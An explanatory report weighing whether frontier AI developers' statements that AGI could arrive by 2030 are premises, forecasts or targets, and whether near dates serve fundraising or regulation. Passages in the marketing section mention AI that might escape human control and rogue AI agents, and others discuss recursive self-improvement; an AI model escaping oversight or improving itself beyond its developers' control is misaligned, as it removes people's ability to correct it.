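# How far to believe AI developers when they say AGI could arrive by 2030

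## What the developers have written about when AGI could arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess program, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, an AGI could do most of the work that people now do at a desk. There is no agreed test for AGI and no agreed date by which it could arrive. The companies that train the most capable general AI models are known as frontier developers. Since 2023, three of them, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), have each published documents that treat AGI, or something stronger, as possible or expected by about 2030.

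AI developers use the prospect of AGI by 2030 to raise money and lobby governments, so critics suspect that the dates serve the companies' business interests. Defenders reply that developers see evidence in unreleased models and their own research that outsiders lack. The disagreement is hard to judge without the exact wording of the developers' claims, which range from "plausible" to "will" and describe several different kinds of machine.

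Google DeepMind has the clearest measure of AGI. Its plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses a level called Exceptional AGI from a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. An Exceptional AGI performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

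Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) gave it four properties:

- intellect that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines;
- the use of every interface open to a person doing digital work;
- the capacity to work through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks;
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

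The company sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This bar is higher than Google DeepMind's. A system that outperformed 99% of skilled accountants, lawyers and programmers but could not match a first-rate biologist or physicist might count as Exceptional AGI, though it would fall short of powerful AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has lately avoided the question of when AGI could arrive. In October 2025, he said that the company would build an automated AI researcher and define that, "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*).

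### Premises, forecasts and targets

A company that names a year may mean one of three things by it.

A developer that says AGI could arrive by 2030 may be stating a planning premise, meaning a possibility that its plans must cover even if it is unlikely. A city can build a sea wall against a once-in-a-century flood without predicting that one will come. If preparation costs C and would avert a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. If the loss would be a hundred times the cost, any probability above 1% is enough. A company that plans for AGI by 2030 is therefore claiming very little about whether it will come by then, and the plan may have been sensible even if it does not.

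A developer's statement about when AGI could arrive may be a forecast, a claim about how likely something is by a given date. Events can count against a forecast. "We expect" is a forecast, and in ordinary English it means that the speaker thinks the thing is more likely than not.

A company that gives a date may instead be setting a target for when it aims to build something. Missing the target is ambiguous evidence, because the technology may have proved harder than the company thought, or the company may have run short of chips or changed its mind. A company's claim to have hit its target also needs care, because the company usually defined success itself.

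The wording usually shows whether a statement is a premise, a forecast or a target. "Plausible" and "could", in a document about preparation, indicate a premise, "we expect" and "will" indicate a forecast, and "our goal" indicates a target. A few statements don't fit any of these categories well.

### 2030 as something to prepare for

Google DeepMind's claim is a premise, and it is stated unusually explicitly. In their extended abstract, Shah and colleagues say they are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI systems will arrive, but "find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030". They use "powerful" in its everyday sense, not Anthropic's. In Section 3.3 they state this as the "uncertain timelines assumption", which holds that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including short ones, in which Exceptional AGI arrives before the end of the current decade.

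Because AGI might come soon, the researchers want an "anytime" approach to safety, made up of measures that a developer could quickly add to its current way of training models. They leave out more foundational research that could take many years, though they grant that it might bring greater safety benefits. If AGI is decades off, their plan will have excluded some of the better work.

The grounds in section 3.3 come in two parts. The first is that published forecasts disagree widely, so nobody can rule much out. Several old forecasts lead the list, among them the statistician I. J. Good's projection, from 1970, of an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years. The ones that bear on the present are these:

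- **A Turing test by 2029.** The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass a demanding version of the test by then. Three judges each interview three humans and one AI for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all, and the AI passes if at least two judges take it for a human. On Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of its users, the probability of a pass rose from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in late October 2024.
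- **Ajeya Cotra's model.** Cotra started from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs and asked when a training run of comparable scale would become affordable. Her subject was "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. In 2020 her median was 2052, with a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040 and put the 15% at 2030.
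- **Tom Davidson's two estimates.** In 2021 Davidson ignored how AI works and reasoned only from comparable past efforts, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. In 2023 he took Cotra's estimates of training requirements, added a model of growing research spending, and reached a median of 2043 for transformative AI.
- **Surveys of AI researchers.** These asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

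These forecasts are enough to make AGI by 2030 plausible, but not much more. The earliest median still ahead, for anything resembling AGI, is 2040. Cotra's 15% is the figure closest to the claim itself, and Davidson's 2023 median draws on her earlier work, so the two are not independent. The only high figure is for the Turing test, which Shah and colleagues offer as perhaps the best example of support for short timelines. It is a weak example because a machine might persuade two judges out of three over a couple of hours of conversation years before it could match the top percentile of skilled adults across most desk work. Every forecast on the list that was later revised moved closer, which favours the early dates, though the researchers do not build on this.

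The second part of the argument is that technology is hard to forecast. The Nobel laureate Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. Herbert Simon, another laureate, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Shah and colleagues cite a 2015 study of 95 AI predictions, in which Armstrong and Sotala found that experts contradicted one another, that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that many forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after the date of their forecast. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI forecasters have "an underwhelming track record" and advise caution about betting heavily on any one future. This caution applies to confident late dates as well as early ones.

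Google DeepMind may have private evidence about when AGI could arrive, but its published case for 2030 relies only on evidence that outsiders can look up. Although the laboratory trains some of the most capable models in the world, section 3.3 contains no results from unreleased models and no measurement of how far AI has sped up the laboratory's own research.

In section 3.1 of the paper, Shah and colleagues address a different question, arguing that the present way of building AI will keep delivering gains until about 2030. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. The section relies heavily on a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues, who looked for obstacles in electricity, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a network, and judged a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4,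 which OpenAI released in March 2023. Fourfold annual growth from that release would reach this level in late 2029. From this, Shah and colleagues infer "meaningful increases" in capability, but not AGI. They stop at 2030 because five years is about as far ahead as they can make informed estimates of these inputs, so the date here is the limit of their forecast rather than an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

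Two years earlier, OpenAI had also taken the end of the decade as a premise. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), it announced a research team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date. OpenAI wrote that such superintelligence "seems far off now", but "we believe it could arrive this decade". In a footnote, it placed superintelligence at "a much higher capability level" than AGI and said it was preparing for the harder case because the speed of development was very uncertain. This premise is bolder than Google DeepMind's because it concerns a more capable system and the post gives no grounds for the date. People tend to confuse the premise with OpenAI's target, which was to solve the core technical problem of alignment, or making AI follow human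 intent, within four years.

### From "could" to "we expect"

Anthropic has gone beyond planning for a possibility and made forecasts, which it states more firmly on some pages than on others.

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. Anthropic sent a PDF on March 6 and put a summary on its website. Anthropic wrote in the PDF that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and in the summary that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Both documents give the same four-part definition of powerful AI.

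The PDF's phrase "could emerge as soon as" sets an earliest date for powerful AI but no latest date, so a failure to arrive in 2027, or even in 2032, would not contradict it. The summary says that powerful AI will arrive within a window of perhaps six months, and it will be wrong if the spring of 2027 passes without it.

The summary also attributes its expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024, but the essay's claim was weaker. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported at the time that Amodei thought such systems could emerge as early as 2026 but could also take "much longer". The summary left out the second possibility and presented the first as an expectation. Haste could explain the change as well as intent could, but a reader who saw only the summary would have come away with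 a forecast more certain than anything in the essay or the matching passage of the PDF.

Anthropic also made an unhedged forecast on the first page of the PDF, before any definition, writing that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Within a single month, the company had therefore committed itself to early 2027 on its website, to January 2029 on the PDF's first page, and to neither date in a third place. It gave little evidence in any of them. In the PDF it cited "current research trajectories" without giving figures, and in the summary it cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, its newest products at the time, as further evidence.

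In January 2026, Amodei again hedged his timeline in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that described humanity as entering a "rite of passage". He wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but might be "considerably further out" (quoted in skybrian's link blog post, *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*). This time he cited a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours' worth of human work with 50% reliability, far more than the models of 2024 could. Because the essay is about dangers to prepare for, its date is best read as a premise.

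By May Anthropic was forecasting again. Its policy paper on competition between the United States and China, *2028* (2026), sketches two versions of that year, "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". The paper ties "transformative AI" to the same "country of geniuses" as before, so the new term seems to describe roughly the same system. It bases the forecast on scaling laws (the pattern by which models improve as developers add computing power and data) and the growing use of AI to develop further AI. As a sign that progress was speeding up, it cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to selected partners in April. With access to it, the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. That is striking evidence of skill at finding bugs, but much weaker evidence of skill in biology or an ability to work alone for weeks.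 *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, lists seven assumptions in the paper that it calls unfounded, the first being that transformative AI will arrive within two years.

Here too, the firmest statement is in the introduction. In the summary that follows, Anthropic writes only that the country of geniuses "may be close at hand".

Anthropic's expected date appears to have moved from early 2027 to 2028 between its 2025 and 2026 statements. Both statements could turn out true, because "to have arrived" by 2028 leaves room for an arrival in 2027. But Anthropic stopped repeating the narrower window. A company that still held the March 2025 view with the same confidence would have had every reason to say so in May 2026, when the window was only months away.

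Anthropic's most careful statement came a few weeks later in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Scientific American dates to June 4, 2026. Its forecast is conditional, and readers can check the arithmetic. It uses METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. Favaro and Clark put the time horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. They estimate that it has recently doubled roughly every four months. Two more doublings from twelve hours would bring it to 48 hours, or six working days, before the end of 2026, and a third would bring it to 96 hours, well over two working weeks, by the spring of 2027. They therefore write that, if the trend holds,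 tasks that take a person days "could come into range this year", and that in 2027 systems could be capable of tasks that take weeks.

This is not a date for AGI, because it concerns only one of the four properties of powerful AI, the capacity to work alone for long stretches. METR's tasks for measuring that capacity are also mostly software, and a model could finish half of the week-long programming tasks without matching a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Favaro and Clark also give no date for the event that interests them most, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Their timeline gives the year as "20XX?", and they write that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" but is not inevitable. They say the trend might stall for lack of chips, energy or a new idea, but they think this is unlikely because no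 curve they can measure has flattened yet.

Unlike Google DeepMind's section 3.3, the post uses private evidence, meaning information that only the developer has. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The post's extrapolation to 2027 is based on METR's public measurements, while the internal figures support a separate claim, that AI is already speeding up AI development.

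### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

OpenAI's recent dates are targets. On October 28, 2025, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a research roadmap on a livestream. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman's goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the second as a fully autonomous system that can run research projects. Pachocki's stated reason was that deep learning would keep improving with scale, particularly with more computation while a model reasons through a problem.

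Reporters sometimes treated the target as a forecast. A writer for The Information called the roadmap a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. A chief scientist who publicly announces a date presumably thinks it attainable, so the target is partly a forecast. But outsiders cannot tell whether he thought the chance was 80% or 30%, and companies set ambitious targets partly to motivate their staff. An automated researcher is also not AGI by definition, since it would do only one occupation. But that occupation is the one most likely to speed up the automation of all the others, which is presumably why Altman was content to offer it in place of a definition of AGI.

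On September 6, 2026, OpenAI restated its second target, an automated researcher by March 2028. It reported "strong progress" towards that target in *Research acceleration* (2026) and said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its first goal, a research intern, on time. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

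The date stayed at March 2028, but the description of the automated researcher changed. In 2025, The Decoder described it as fully autonomous; in 2026, OpenAI described one "that can work under human supervision". The two descriptions might be compatible, and The Decoder was paraphrasing, but a supervised system is easier to build and to declare finished. OpenAI also said that it would slow or stop development if it could not safeguard its systems, and that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the technology fell short or OpenAI chose to slow or stop.

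In order of date, the statements and their stated grounds are as follows.

| Document | Date | Wording | What would arrive | Type of claim | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment* | July 2023 | "could arrive this decade" | Superintelligence, well above AGI | Premise | None for the date |
| Anthropic, PDF to the White House | March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI (four properties) | Premise | "Current research trajectories" |
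| Anthropic, same PDF, first page | March 2025 | "will be built during this Administration" | Powerful AI | Forecast, by January 2029 | None beside the claim |
| Anthropic, web summary | March 2025 | "we expect", "late 2026 or early 2027" | Powerful AI | Forecast | Amodei's 2024 essay; recent products |
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | April 2025 | "plausible", "by 2030" | Exceptional AGI (99th percentile of skilled adults) | Premise | Published forecasts; the difficulty of forecasting |
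| OpenAI livestream, as in The Decoder | October 2025 | Intern by September 2026, researcher by March 2028 | Automated AI researcher | Target | Continued scaling of deep learning |
| Amodei's 2026 essay, as in skybrian | January 2026 | "as little as 1–2 years away" | Powerful AI | Premise | METR's task measurements |
| Anthropic, *2028* | May 2026 | "we expect" it "to have arrived" by 2028 | Transformative AI ("country of geniuses") | Forecast | Scaling laws; AI speeding up AI development |
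| Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* | June 2026 | "If this trend holds", week-long tasks in 2027 | Longer tasks done alone; no date for self-improvement | Conditional forecast | METR's trend; internal data for the wider argument |
| OpenAI, *Research acceleration* | September 2026 | "by March of 2028" | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target | Internal measurements of agent use |

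## The charge that near AGI dates raise money and valuations

An investor who believes AGI is four years away will pay more for a share of the company building it than one who expects it in 2060. Critics of the AI industry think this explains the developers' dates better than any evidence about the technology does.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology* (2025) that AGI is central to the companies' "sales pitch for investment". The companies need a constant supply of capital because their current way of building AI takes ever more chips and data, and they justify asking for it by saying that AGI is near. The same promise makes objections seem minor. According to the institute, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has dismissed concerns about the climate impact of data centres on the ground that AGI has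 the best chance of solving climate change. As a precedent, the institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s in the hope of general advances in AI, but which failed to meet even its own goals.

The institute exaggerates when it writes that AI firms "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away". The nearest date in the developers' documents is Anthropic's late 2026, which was more than a year and a half away when the company gave it. The charge doesn't depend on the exaggeration, because 2027 or 2030 is near enough to interest an investor.

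In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) criticise the term itself. They call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that most definitions of it suit the finances of whoever offers them. Nobody can hold executives to a promise without a clear definition, and meanwhile the investment and public money arrive. Hanna and Bender begin with Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, who said in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon". He was standing beside President Trump at the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI.

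Some of the people who make the charge take AGI seriously. Jessica Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, before she published *The AI Timelines Scam* in 2019. She argued that near predictions bring in more funding than distant ones, and she was especially suspicious of an organisation that kept its reasons secret, because outsiders could not check them. She was responding to a claim that AGI would probably arrive within twenty years, while developers now talk about two to five years.

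### How a near date turns into money

Suppose that AGI would make a company worth $10 trillion, and that an investor wants a return of 20% a year for taking the risk. If AGI is five years away, the prospect is worth 10/1.2⁵ trillion dollars today, or about $4 trillion. If it is twenty years away, the prospect is worth 10/1.2²⁰ trillion, or about $0.26 trillion. Bringing the date forward by fifteen years multiplies the value by about fifteen, even if the machine's abilities and the odds of anyone building it stay the same. The date matters even more to venture capital funds, because most of them promise to return their investors' money within about ten years, and a machine expected in 2045 would arrive too late to be of use to them.

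A near date also changes what investors think they are buying. They compare the possible market for AGI to the wages of everyone who works at a desk, rather than to the part of the software market a chatbot could win. If the first company to build AGI will pull far ahead of its rivals, an investor who waits a year may miss the only chance to back it. Heavy losses, which would count against an ordinary software company, begin to look like necessary early investment.

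Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype about a product, which fades when the product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so that almost nothing in the present can refute it. He argues that AGI's promoters treat it as near enough that investors must act now, but far enough away that nobody can complain that it hasn't come.

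Anthropic's statements of March 2025 fit this description fairly well. An investor is likely to remember the firm date on the company's website, and if that date proves wrong, the company can point to the hedged version it sent to the White House. But "late 2026 or early 2027" is a specific prediction, and so is OpenAI's March 2028. A company that cared only about never being proved wrong would not have published either.

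### Warnings as advertising

Several critics think talk of catastrophe attracts investors. *Seria o AIpocalipse uma grande campanha de marketing?* (2026), a column in the Brazilian magazine Exame, compares AI with cars. A carmaker who admitted that his car might decide for itself where to take the driver would lose customers, whereas an AI executive who admits that his product might escape human control makes it sound extraordinarily powerful, and his listeners start to wonder what it could do for their own businesses. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour draws the financial conclusion that work capable of ending the human race must also be important enough to demand unprecedented investment. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher interviewed in Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), thinks the warnings also create dependence, because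 a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate presents itself as indispensable.

*AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column in The Straits Times, offers a precedent. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because it was supposedly too dangerous to release. The company later released it, and the only result was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building. The column puts Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in the same tradition, but the cases differ because Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, evidence that the column itself calls "unsettling". A warning can be correct and also be good publicity. Exame's columnist likewise writes that the risk may be real and the concern honest without cancelling the commercial effect.

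The technology critic Paris Marx goes further in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), arguing that stories of rogue AI agents and predictions of disaster generate press and impress potential investors. Marx was responding in part to Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and who accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon is an awkward example for the theory, because a former employee who publicly attacks his old company is unlikely to be advertising it, even if the attack impresses some investors.

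In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, puts much of the blame on campaigners outside the companies who wanted to slow AI down. He argues that by insisting AGI was imminent, they gave the companies free publicity and made them "tremendously wealthy" on a promise not yet delivered. His explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied. Marcus has also described some of the companies' own statements as "pre-IPO marketing", in remarks that Daily Sabah reported in June 2026. He was talking about OpenAI's and Anthropic's suggestions that the industry might slow down, not about AGI dates, and he read those suggestions as an effort to calm a hostile public.

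None of these critics measures whether warnings raise a company's value. The best evidence so far comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) of shares. About 93 of its 335 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong, so the page count proves little. The tone is more revealing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger thezvi, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot", in an effort to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If Anthropic's executives thought that fear sold shares, they had every reason to use it in this document. Lawyers may have toned down the language, but the result is still the opposite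 of what the marketing theory predicts.

### The sums at stake

The financial motive critics point to is large. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, which Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest single funding round by a private technology start-up. By December 2026 it was hoping to sell shares privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a target it had already reduced, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

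Both companies announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary papers for an IPO. Anthropic filed its draft confidentially, with the option to sell shares after regulators finished their review. That month, Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, asked what the prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's recent revenue, scaled up to a full year, was then close to $50 billion, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time*. OpenAI's revenue was lower.

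Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October. In November it priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* put the valuation at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and restricted shares. Investors had earlier talked of $2 trillion. EconoTimes puts the final proceeds at about $119.5 billion, including a private placement. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reported that even before the price rose to $83, each of the company's seven founders expected to keep a stake worth more than $17 billion.

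Alberto argued in June that the companies were hurrying to the stock market because the story that AGI was almost here had a "fleeting shelf life", and that businesses were already losing patience with what AI cost them. He also described both companies as bleeding cash, which was wrong about Anthropic. By June 30 it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures thezvi reproduces. It could have carried on for some time without selling shares, but it had also promised cloud providers around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, so it did need capital to meet those commitments.

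Alberto thinks the executives sincerely expect superintelligence soon, but are passing the risk of being wrong to pension funds and small investors. This charge is more plausible than deliberate deception, and it does less to discredit their AGI dates, because a sincere forecast may be based on some evidence.

### AGI as $100 billion in profits

A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft has convinced many critics that AGI is a commercial idea presented as a scientific one. Microsoft, for years OpenAI's largest backer, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, so the two companies had to agree on what would count as AGI. In December 2024, reporters wrote that under the agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate $100 billion in profits.

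The leak does show that OpenAI used one definition of AGI with its main investor and another with the public. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and doesn't mention profit. A system could meet that definition and still lose money, or make $100 billion without meeting it by doing a few things very well.

The clause is weak evidence that near dates raise money, however, because it made AGI harder to declare. OpenAI was losing money, so it could not have met the test soon, however capable its models became. Microsoft benefited from the delay because it stood to lose access once AGI was declared. The clause is also a poor example of vagueness. Hanna and Bender, who object to AGI mainly because nobody can define it, concede that this definition was "much more well-defined" than the others.

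OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms for their partnership in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and the announcement contained no profit test. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. These changes left Microsoft with much less to lose if OpenAI declared AGI.

### What the companies told investors

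AI developers have a motive and an opportunity to use near AGI dates to raise money, but this doesn't prove that they do. The charge would be much stronger if a company had asked investors for money on the basis of a predicted date for AGI.

The closest known example is Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors. According to the pitch document, which TechCrunch obtained and reported on that April, Anthropic said its models could begin to automate large portions of the economy. It also believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Anthropic was predicting when a decisive lead would form, and may or may not have had AGI in mind. But its sales argument matches the critics' description, because it combined an enormous market and a near date with a warning that latecomers would be shut out.

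Other documents connect funding to AGI without giving a date. Belsunces Gonçalves reports that OpenAI raised its $40 billion round explicitly to pay for AGI research. SoftBank led that round less than three months after Son said AGI was coming very soon, although he may have been promoting an investment he had already decided to make. None of this shows that OpenAI chose its dates to persuade him.

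In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that AI might change the world economy more than electricity, the internet or even the industrial revolution did, according to a draft reported in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. According to thezvi, the core of the company's plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. None of thezvi's ten main findings from the filing is a date for AGI. Anthropic was promoting the size of the change and its own position against rivals, and apparently left the year out of its main argument.

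Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that shifting AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles is easier to check. He offers no data for it, only a series of statements, such as Altman's assertion in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. OpenAI's $40 billion round followed three months later, but these companies have raised money so often that almost any statement they make will fall shortly before a round.

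The IPO filings of June 2026 are a better test. If the need for money set the dates, they should have moved closer as the largest share sale in history approached. Anthropic's date moved later, from early 2027 to 2028, in a policy paper it published in May, a few weeks before it filed. OpenAI said in June that it expected AI to be doing its own research by March 2028, the same date it had given the previous October. Although legal reasons for caution before a share sale may have held the dates back, neither company brought its date forward when it had more to gain from a near one than ever before.

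### Whether the valuations need AGI at all

Defenders of the companies answer the fundraising charge by saying that the businesses are now worth a great deal without AGI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the same months, but about $72 billion of that came from an accounting rule. Investors had lent the company money that would convert into shares, and as the shares rose in value, the rule counted the increase in what Anthropic owed as a loss. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

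Anthropic's valuation appears to have followed its revenue. Investors valued the company at 19 to 20 times its revenue run rate in June and 18 to 19 times in November. Over that period, the run rate grew by more than 60% and the valuation by about 55%. The two valuations may not count shares in the same way, but they give no sign that talk of AGI pushed the valuation up faster than revenue.

A multiple of eighteen still assumes a lot of growth. Suppose that shareholders want a return of 10% a year for five years, and that by 2031 the market values Anthropic at six times its revenue, as it might a mature and profitable technology company. Anthropic would then need revenue of about $400 billion, five times its run rate in October. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about that much in 2025, mainly from advertising, so an investor could pay $83 a share without believing that AGI will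 ever arrive.

Some of the revenue might itself depend on forecasts of near AGI, if businesses are buying AI for fear of being left behind. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, as saying that AI has produced no financial payoff for American companies outside the technology industry. If he is right, many customers are paying for results they have yet to see. Even so, the number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 by the end of September 2026, and the company's run rate kept climbing after Alberto reported in June that large companies were cutting back.

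Revenue is a better answer to this charge for 2026 than for earlier years. In 2023, when Anthropic told investors that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be impossible to catch, it had no business of this size to show them and was raising money mostly on its prospects.

Google also complicates the charge, because it can fund AI research from its advertising profits, yet Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind still treat AGI by 2030 as plausible. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% in 2011, before the present boom, as Belsunces Gonçalves notes. DeepMind was then a young start-up, but a date seventeen years away would have done little to attract investors who wanted quick returns.

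Google profits when others believe in AGI, because it owns shares in Anthropic, which plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services. Yet its safety paper makes a weaker claim than its rivals do. Google DeepMind, which has the least need of outside money, calls AGI by 2030 plausible, while Anthropic, which has raised over $140 billion from investors, has said it expects something more powerful even sooner. We would expect this pattern if the fundraising charge were true, but three companies are too few to establish it. It also doesn't fit what Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in June 2025, which was that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030".

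## The charge that near AGI dates serve regulatory aims

Governments can give AI companies things that investors can't, such as building permits, export controls and protection from lawsuits. Critics accuse the companies of using the prospect of AGI to get them, but disagree about what the companies want. Some allege regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself. On this view, alarm about AI leads to rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Others allege that talk of future machines distracts lawmakers from the harm AI does now. Still others say the companies invoke a race with China to win public support and lighter rules.

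### Rules that smaller rivals can't afford

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments, according to Daily Sabah.

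Capture works because much of the cost of obeying a law is the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year in staff, tests and lawyers. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at about $7 billion in October 2025, so the company would spend about 0.14% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 10%. If Sacks is right, we would expect Anthropic to have favoured demanding rules with few exemptions.

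In 2024, a California bill called SB 1047 gave Anthropic a chance to support regulation. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, and the state could have sued them over inadequate plans even if nobody had been harmed. In July, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would not support the bill as it stood. It wanted them to drop the new state agency that would oversee developers, let companies decide what went into their plans, and limit most penalties to cases where a catastrophe had happened. It also wanted developers to have 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours. One of its objections was that the agency might harm start-ups.

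Legislators made many of these changes but not all. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". Newsom vetoed the bill. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork is unlikely to have spent the summer trying to reduce it.

Anthropic was much keener on the next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had asked for a year earlier. The state can fine developers that don't comply. But companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt, so the start-up in the example above would pay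 nothing. The exemption protects the companies that Sacks said Anthropic was harming, and Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of it. He may have had critics like Sacks in mind, since KQED quotes him as saying that Anthropic didn't want to be "accused of stifling competition".

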